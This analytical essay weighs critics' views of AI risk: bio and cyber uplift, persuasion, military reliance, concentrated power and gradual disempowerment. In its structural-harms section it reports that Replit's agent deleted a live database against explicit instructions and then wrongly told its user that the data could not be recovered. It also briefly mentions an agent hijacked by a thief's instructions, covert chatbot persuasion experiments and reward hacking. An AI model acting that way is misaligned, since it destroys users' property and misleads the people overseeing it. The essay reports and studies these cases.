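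His claim about practical expertise also has critics. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* with four colleagues at SecureBio who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They argue that "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher, or in weeks without one, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual contest to engineer living things. Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills.

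The trial supports part of this. More than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so learning the separate skills is evidently much easier than completing a whole sequence. LeCun's rocket engineers face the same difficulty, but they get an engine to work after a dozen explosions, and an attacker who can fail in private can also keep trying.

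### Attackers who already know how

A trained biologist doesn't need a language model to teach them basic lab technique. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists may not have intended to make weapons, since the same research can often serve medicine. Gounder, a doctor, points out that Anthropic stepped in voluntarily and that there are no legal safeguards against such use.

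AI mainly helps people like these with design. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can already run some specialized biological design software by themselves, which lets an expert try far more designs than before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions a test in which every agent did better than the median human expert at tasks that included designing pieces of DNA and automating laboratory work. Trained scientists could do the most harm, but there seems to be no laboratory trial of them comparable to the one with beginners, so researchers know least about this group.

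The result of the dependence test therefore depends on the attacker. Beginners working alone need an adviser that can predict what will happen in an experiment and work out from a photograph why one failed. That takes some physical competence, though not the ability to move anything. If the AI lacks that competence and the beginners cannot pay someone who has it, many of them will fail. A missing world model could remove perhaps half of the danger that AI adds in their case, though that is a guess and the trial was too small to support a precise figure. It removes very little of the added danger from a team with its own biologists, who already have the lab skills and judgment. The protection against both kinds of attacker will also shrink as automated laboratories improve.

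Mitchell is optimistic about biology for a different reason. When her interviewer from The Hub suggested that regulation had so far kept gene editing from becoming the threat many people had feared, she agreed, and expected governments to do the same with AI. Marcus's belief that a home-made weapon could eventually be stopped also relies on human institutions, such as hospitals and vaccine makers. Even if he is right, the weapon could cause a disaster first, just as Covid-19 killed millions of people before the pandemic eased.

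### Claude Mythos Preview

The world-model argument is much weaker for computer attacks, because they require no laboratory work. The main public dispute about such attacks concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and decided not to release to the public. According to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), the company said the model was too good at finding unknown security flaws, and for the time being offered it only to selected companies, such as Microsoft and Apple, to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing.

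Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Thomas Friedman of the New York Times interrupted his writing about the war with Iran to tell readers about a "stunning advance". LeCun, by contrast, posted on April 9, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (NewsX, 2026). Business Today (2026) reports that some critics think Anthropic's emphasis on safety may also serve its strategic interests.

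LeCun had already made that accusation himself. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun complained that companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

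Anthropic has an interest in impressing customers and in rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. LeCun has interests too, since he worked for a company that released open models and now runs one that is developing an alternative to language models. But a company can exaggerate for commercial reasons and still have a dangerous product, so tests of the model are better evidence of danger than anyone's motives.

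In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review distinguished finding a flaw, which means noticing a mistake in a program that might let an intruder in, from exploiting it, which means writing code that gets in. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether the model brought much practical gain in finding them.

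LeCun was therefore right to be suspicious of some of the drama, since the evidence is weakest for finding flaws, the ability that Ars Technica's report emphasized. But he was wrong to dismiss all of it. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in April, so ordinary progress would have produced a model about as good at exploiting flaws by November. Even if the fuss about Mythos was premature, it would have been premature by only a few months.

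Anthropic soon gave the public access to this level of ability. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

LeCun's objections to the Mythos story don't depend on world models, and it would be hard for him to use that argument, since he accepts that language models are good at code. A human attacker can choose the target, judge which results are useful and decide when to stop. Physical competence matters only if the attacker wants physical effects. Someone trying to cause deaths by shutting down a power grid has to know how the equipment will respond, but they can recruit an engineer, and breaking a machine usually takes less understanding than repairing it. For cyberattacks in general, almost none of the risk depends on physical competence,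 much as with agents that escape on their own.

### Whether defenders gain more

LeCun's better argument about cyberattacks, which he made in Seoul, is that AI may favour defenders. He had already told The Hub in 2023 that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than bad ones and will have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He repeated the idea to Fridman as "my good AI against your bad AI".

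Mitchell has endorsed a version of this argument. In March 2025, she and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took a question about bad actors during a public conversation at Princeton, transcribed in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. Narayanan answered that if the worry is that AI will beat humans at finding software flaws, "that battle was lost 10 or 20 years ago", when automated tools took over much of the work. He said those tools had often helped defenders more than attackers, because developers used them to fix flaws before releasing their software. He thought that in many cases AI would not change the balance. Mitchell replied, "I agree with all of that," though his answer had also covered other subjects.

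Narayanan's history is reassuring about finding flaws, because a developer who finds one can remove it, but less so about exploiting them. Epoch AI saw the clearest jump in exploiting flaws a year later. Defenders write exploit code to test their own systems, but it is more useful to attackers.

A simple model shows what the balance depends on. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, that defenders repair each one in time with probability f, and that attackers manage to exploit any flaw that remains with probability g. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attackers get in is

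1 − (1 − (1 − f) g)^n.

If there are 100 flaws, and the defenders find 95% of them (f) and the attackers find 20% (g), the attackers have a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. If only the defenders have AI, and it raises f to 99%, that chance falls to 18%. If the attackers have the same AI and it raises g to 80%, the chance is 55%. In this invented example, AI helps the defenders a little when both sides have it and a great deal when only they do.

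Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders that kind of head start. It follows LeCun's principle that the good side should have the more powerful AI, yet he has campaigned against keeping models closed. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he compared the decision to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

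LeCun has a reasonable case against a ban based on nationality, because a hospital in France also has to defend itself and the ban leaves it without the best tools. But if a company releases a powerful model to everyone at once, attackers can start using it immediately, while many organizations take weeks or months to install fixes. LeCun's principle works best if defenders get access before others, which requires somebody to restrict access for a while.

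The cryptocurrency theft that Marcus wrote about in 2025 is a reason to doubt that defenders will keep up. A thief can easily turn an agent against its owner if the agent cannot tell the owner's instructions from the thief's, so a lack of understanding can help attackers.

### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion requires predicting people. Marcus and Mitchell both think a world model should cover minds, so a version of the world-model argument could apply to persuasion, even though physical competence is irrelevant to it. But none of the three critics makes that argument in the statements described here.

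Mitchell told The Hub that AI could "magnify disinformation" in an already polarized society, and might even disrupt economies, but that none of this would threaten humanity's existence. Marcus treats mass persuasion as one part of a larger catastrophe. In his essay on extinction, he listed what it might take to "really screw up the planet" with AI, including substantial influence over the world's information and a large number of devoted followers, both of which he thought Elon Musk had.

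Fridman asked LeCun whether an AI that could convince anyone of anything would be comparable to nuclear weapons. LeCun said no. If Vladimir Putin had an AI that tried to talk to every American, he argued, it would end up talking to their AI assistants instead. He expects these assistants to handle all of a person's dealings with the digital world, to be at least as smart as the hostile AI, and to filter out its messages like spam. He gave much the same answer about a rogue country that uses AI to push another towards civil war.

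This argument is also about defence. LeCun assumes that an AI could be good at persuading people, and experiments from 2026 suggest he is right. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more worrying, because giving away money is a bigger sacrifice than telling a researcher you have changed your mind.

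The study is good evidence that language models have at least rough social competence. An attacker only needs the persuasion to work, so it doesn't matter to them whether the model has a picture of the listener's mind or, as a critic could argue, simply produces relevant facts faster than any human can.

A second experiment found that hidden persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

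The covert chatbot may have had less effect because it had to wait for the subject to arise, and so made its case less often or less fully. The result counts against the fear that a popular assistant could quietly change a whole nation's politics, at least within two months and on one issue, though a shift of one point could still decide a very close election. The larger effect requires people to take part in an openly persuasive conversation, and a propagandist may struggle to get millions of opponents to do that.

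The finding helps LeCun's proposal, because openly persuasive messages are easier for a filter to recognize. But many people enjoy propaganda that supports what they already believe, and would not want their assistant to hide it. Also, in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the persuasion came from the chatbot people were talking to, so an attacker who controlled somebody's assistant would not have to get past the filter. LeCun answers that people should be able to choose among many assistants, built on open models, so that no single one can brainwash everybody.

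A filter should work better against fraud, because almost everybody wants protection from it. But the attacker's task is also easier. The agent in the earlier fraud example had to fool only one clerk in a hundred, while a propagandist has to change many people's minds to win an election. Neither experiment tested fraud, and giving to charity after talking to an honest canvasser differs from paying a false invoice. Still, the donation result suggests that an AI can persuade people to give money.

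The world-model argument removes almost none of the risk from propaganda or fraud, because neither requires physical competence and the models' social competence is already good enough to be useful. There are better reasons to doubt that persuasion alone would cause a catastrophe. Somebody would have to persuade a great many people to do something extreme, such as fight a civil war, while opponents argued back with AI of their own. Getting people to take up arms would require a much larger change than shifting their opinion of an economic policy by 21 points.

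## Harm from handing power to AI or to those who own it

In a structural scenario, harm comes from decisions that seem sensible, or at least profitable, to the people who make them. It requires no attacker and no AI with its own aims. For example, an army buys targeting software, a few companies win most of the market for AI assistants, or employers replace their staff with agents. Critics who dismiss an AI takeover often accept these scenarios, and some say AI's poor understanding of the world is one of the causes.

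### Weak understanding as a source of danger

At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun warned that today's agents might be dangerous because they act without being able to predict the consequences. The university quotes him as calling this "a very bad way" to produce an action. He did not specify how much harm he expected. The amount of harm depends largely on what an agent has permission to do, since one that can make payments may bankrupt its owner, while one that can only draft emails may embarrass them.

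Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Marcus had made a similar complaint, but about the people who install the systems. He wrote that companies were putting language models into everything from cars to medicine to government, and that the models might eventually command drones and even nuclear weapons. He thought we should not necessarily want unreliable AI everywhere in the chain of decisions. He also quoted with approval Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose extinction story he rejects, as saying that the AI industry is decades away from the level of safety in the Chernobyl control room on the night the reactor exploded.

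LeCun's remedy is to build a machine that can predict what its actions will do. Marcus wants regulation, legal liability, audits and international treaties, because he doesn't trust companies to keep voluntary promises. His measures could apply to the systems already in use, whereas LeCun's remedy requires a new kind of machine to be built first.

Mitchell has had this worry since at least 2019, when she wrote in her book on AI that the most worrisome short-term danger was people giving AI systems "too much autonomy" without being fully aware of their limitations (quoted in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*). She later told The Next Web (2020) that people might trust self-driving cars in conditions the cars could not handle safely.

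In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she explained why people misjudge these systems so easily. If a person is good at one task, we can usually assume they are good at similar ones, but this doesn't hold for AI. One of her examples is a neural network from 2018 that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. A clinic that tested the network on similar photographs would have thought it excellent, and might then have used it on patients whose lesions were photographed without rulers.

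A failure from July 2025 fits LeCun's complaint closely. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he was able to recover it. The agent had been wrong about both what a command would do and whether anyone could undo it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones.

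The damage was small because the agent controlled one small company's records. Most failures that users report also seem fairly mild, judging by the complaints collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild. Larger harm would require agents with more authority, or many agents failing together.

Thousands of organizations may use the same model, so a bad update can cause the same mistake in all of them on the same day, whereas a badly trained clerk makes mistakes in only one office. Marcus noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced its model Grok's praise of Hitler that July to about three small changes in the system. He inferred that the company was controlling its model by trial and error.

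Making a system more reliable may not help if people respond by handing over far more decisions and checking fewer of them. This invented example shows how:

| | Early system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions people hand over | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Share of mistakes people catch | 90% | 10% |
| Mistakes that take effect | 10 | 9,000 |

The improved system is ten times as accurate, but each decision is almost as likely to do harm (0.9%, down from 1%) because people have nearly stopped checking. It also makes a thousand times as many decisions. A very inaccurate system does little damage because people soon stop relying on it. The greatest danger may come from a system that works well enough for people to trust it but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. In the earlier formula, such a system would raise *a*, the chance that a missing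 competence causes a catastrophe by itself.

### Would anyone trust such a system with weapons?

The obvious objection is that people will not give so much authority to a system they know is unreliable. LeCun made a similar argument in 2023, saying people were not stupid enough to give infinite power to systems they had not tested thoroughly. Companies have good reasons to be careful, since they may lose customers or face lawsuits when a system fails. If this objection is right, public failures will slow adoption, and people will be most cautious where mistakes can kill.

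Grok does not support the objection well. Within about a week of Grok praising Hitler, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using it, which Marcus noted with alarm. That same month the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The contracts show that a company need not lose its military customers after a spectacular failure, though not that the department had handed over any dangerous decisions, since using a chatbot for paperwork is very different from letting it fire a missile.

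A dispute in February 2026 provides better evidence, some for the objection and some against it. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. This fits the objection, since the company withheld authority from a system it considered unreliable. But the department had demanded permission for every lawful use, and it responded by labelling Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Officials said they had no plans to use the models for such weapons. Even so, a supplier that refuses a use for safety reasons can lose business to one that allows it.

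One troubling military case involves an older kind of AI. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information.

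If the officers' account is right, an error rate of 10% would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Lavender isn't a language model, so the case isn't evidence about what language models understand. By their account, though, the army knew the error rate and used the software anyway, which suggests that armies don't always wait for software to be reliable before they rely on it. A human officer still made the final decision, but 20 seconds is too short to investigate anything, so in practice the software decided many of the cases.

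Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement isn't binding, and it covers the final order rather than the software that advises the people who give it. Tom Nichols of The Atlantic, whom Marcus quoted, accepts that AI may help to sort data quickly and to tell a real attack from an error, but he calls it spectacularly dangerous to let AI take over some of the burden of deciding.

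A false alarm in 1983 shows what kind of understanding an adviser would need. A Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. That expectation came from what he knew about how a country would start a nuclear war, not from the satellite data.

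An AI adviser's recommendations might reflect this too, since its training data includes a great deal about nuclear strategy. But it would have to be right almost every time, because a disastrous mistake could not be undone. If it mistook just 1% of false alarms for attacks, and commanders always followed its advice, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten false alarms would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

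The objection is partly right, because people do seem reluctant to give AI formal control over the most dangerous weapons. But they are less careful about informal control, where a person signs off on whatever the software recommends. Informal control is also harder to ban, because a human still officially makes the decision.

### Power in a few hands

Marcus's July 2025 essay also describes a disaster that one powerful person could cause. He lists eleven things it might take to "really screw up the planet". Six of them concern the person's power: planet-wide reach, influence over the world's information, devoted followers, leverage over governments, people on the ground in much of the world, and a desire for military contracts. Another three concern the person's character: impulsiveness, contempt for convention, and either malice or reckless indifference to humanity.

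The AI in this scenario need only be "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)" and poorly controlled by its owner, so a critic cannot dismiss the scenario by showing that language models understand little. Marcus had Musk in mind, but he later widened the warning to anyone with exceptional power and little restraint. He based his 3% estimate for extinction on this scenario, though most versions of it would stop far short of that.

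As a small example of control over an AI, he also noted that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a question, even one about pizza. If an assistant did the same for questions about elections, and hundreds of millions of people relied on it, its owner would have an extraordinary amount of influence, even if the assistant were not very intelligent.

LeCun has much the same worry. In a keynote at the United Nations in June 2026, he predicted that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports his warning that control of these systems by a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would be "very dangerous" for cultural and linguistic diversity, democracy and human rights. He is therefore much more worried about who owns AI than about what AI might do by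 itself.

His concern doesn't depend on AI acquiring a world model. He considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, yet he expects such systems to become powerful enough in public life to threaten democracy. An assistant doesn't need physical competence to influence people. It can affect what they read by choosing which sources to summarize, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that it can also influence their opinions, at least when it argues openly.

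LeCun's remedy is open-source AI. He is involved in Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train one shared model. Each partner would train on its own cultural material and pass on only the resulting weights, without handing over the material. He thinks the combined effort could surpass the companies' models. According to Vaughan-Nichols, delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported the general idea because their countries would otherwise only be customers.

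If it works, this would make it harder for one company to decide what everyone reads. It would do less to prevent Marcus's scenario, because a reckless billionaire can also download an open model. Someone must also pay for the chips to run the shared model, and countries that cannot afford to build their own may have to rent them from the same large companies. Openness also gives attackers access to the model, a risk that LeCun tends to play down.

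Marcus returned to the subject of concentrated power in a September 2026 essay that told readers not to fear extinction by 2030. He called the concentration of power "highly dangerous" in itself and suggested that support for OpenAI and Anthropic might turn out to rank among humanity's worst mistakes. The essay is therefore not a general reassurance about AI, though its title might suggest one.

Mitchell has said less on the subject. She told Riley in March 2026 that in earlier decades, when the military paid for most American AI research, people in the field mainly worried that the military would use their work for autonomous weapons. They worried less about large companies because there was little to sell. She said the concern about weapons had recently come back.

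### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many people who worry about present-day harms are suspicious when the heads of AI companies talk about the end of the world. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) responded to calls from Sam Altman, Amodei and Musk, all in one week in September, to slow AI development. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", among which she includes the use of AI in war. She also pointed out that the warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

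Marcus agrees that the talk does damage, but he blames people who warn of doom more than he blames the companies' public relations. He says every prediction that AI will kill everyone makes the technology sound so powerful that investors put in billions more, and that this has made the leading companies richer and helped concentrate power in their hands.

LeCun also thinks the warnings are harmful, but for nearly the opposite reason. He told Forlini that telling the public AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the warnings are unlikely to be a clever way to attract money. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. That counts a little against Marcus's version, though share prices over a few days are weak evidence of what venture capitalists do over a decade.

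Even if all three are right that the warnings do harm, the warnings could still be true. The distraction argument would support ignoring extinction risk only if attention to one problem reduces attention to the other, and Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it does.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall thinks people who put numbers on the chance of extinction are making them up. But he also noticed left-leaning critics reflexively rejecting the warnings as more industry hype, an answer he thought came too easily because it fitted what they already believed. He concludes from the warnings that developers are quickly improving a technology that often does things they did not intend and sometimes cheats. That should concern people worried about AI in welfare offices or armies as much as those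 who fear extinction.

Mitchell makes the concern more specific in *Jagged Intelligence*, where she argues that the words we use for AI affect how we regulate it. If we think of AI as a tool, we may regulate each use, as we do with medical devices and cars, but if we think of it as an agent that might go rogue, we are more likely to limit the computing power that companies can use for training. A government can have both kinds of rule, and they deal with different problems. A limit on computing power would not have protected patients from the network that relied on rulers, and rules for medical devices would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

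### Jobs

LeCun has been fairly relaxed about unemployment. In June 2023 he told the BBC that AI would not put many people out of work permanently, though he said nobody knew what the most common jobs would be in 20 years. That prediction still allows for a painful period of adjustment. At Brown he told students who doubted whether college was worth it that industry wanted more people with advanced degrees. That may be good advice for future researchers, but we can infer little from it about the job prospects of workers such as bookkeepers.

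The evidence so far supports him. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's earlier warnings of a "white-collar bloodbath". The finding is more credible because it comes from inside a company whose chief executive had predicted the opposite.

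Eleven days earlier, hundreds of economists had urged governments to act immediately on AI's effects on the economy, including the risk that it displaces workers, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They and McCrory could both be right, because he was describing the present and they were worried about the future. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply in about a year, and employers take time to reorganize around a new tool. If they do reorganize, the harm to people may go beyond lost wages.

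### Gradual disempowerment

In the best-known account of how this could happen, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the process "gradual disempowerment". They argue that even slow, steady improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without any machine seeking power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests. People partly steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need them, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
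2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Companies and countries that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
3. As these systems need people less, people lose influence over them. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a government that can collect its taxes from automated companies has less reason to please voters.
4. AI then pursues whatever the systems already reward, such as profit or attention, more aggressively than people did, including where the rewards conflict with what people want.
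5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that have become richer can buy political influence, for example, and changes in culture can make people readier to accept the result.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, and humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

The third step is easiest to see in wages. If a machine can do a job as well as a person for $5 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that. People may still find work, as they did after earlier inventions, because there may not be enough machines for every task, but that work may not pay enough to live on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of the scenario in which people can no longer afford basic necessities.

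Most of the reasons for not worrying about an AI takeover do not apply to this scenario. LeCun's point that machines have no drive to dominate is irrelevant, because the harm could arise even if machines do exactly what their owners want. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks the problem would remain even if every AI followed its operator's goals. He puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, though nobody has the data to support such a precise figure. The argument that people can stop at a checkpoint is also weaker, because there is no single decision to refuse. Each company that replaces a department with AI makes a small choice that probably saves it money.

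Democracies could still tax automated companies, share the proceeds and reserve certain decisions for humans. If the change were slow, they would have decades to do so. The scenario's weakness is that it assumes people will repeatedly fail to use their influence while they still have it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that whoever acts first loses out to competitors, and this may be true of a country that slows down alone. But competition does not always prevent such measures, since countries have kept labour laws and welfare systems through a century of it.

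*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that such accounts assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. World-model skeptics could use this point, because people will keep much of their bargaining power if language models stop improving well before they can do most jobs.

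How much influence people keep depends on which competence AI lacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable", and treats the harm as the unintended, combined result of many systems. The "variable" rating seems right because different parts of the process need different skills. AI that only handles text could replace many accountants, journalists and civil servants, and could advise the ministers who remain, but it could not replace nurses, electricians or most soldiers. As long as governments and companies need those workers, they have to take some account of what the workers want.

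If AI stayed bad at physical tasks, that would therefore offer real protection against the complete version of the scenario, more than it does against hacking or propaganda. The protection is incomplete because people can keep their jobs and still lose influence over decisions. An electrician whose employer, news and government all rely on AI for their decisions could still earn a wage and go on strike, but might have little influence over anything except the wage. The protection would also disappear if robots became good enough, and they improved quickly in 2026.

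LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell do not seem to have addressed gradual disempowerment by name, but that does not mean they reject it. Each has accepted some part of it. LeCun fears that a few companies will control what people read, and Marcus fears the power those companies are gaining. Mitchell shares Weizenbaum's worry about people giving up control to machines, which he raised when writing about programs that understood nothing.
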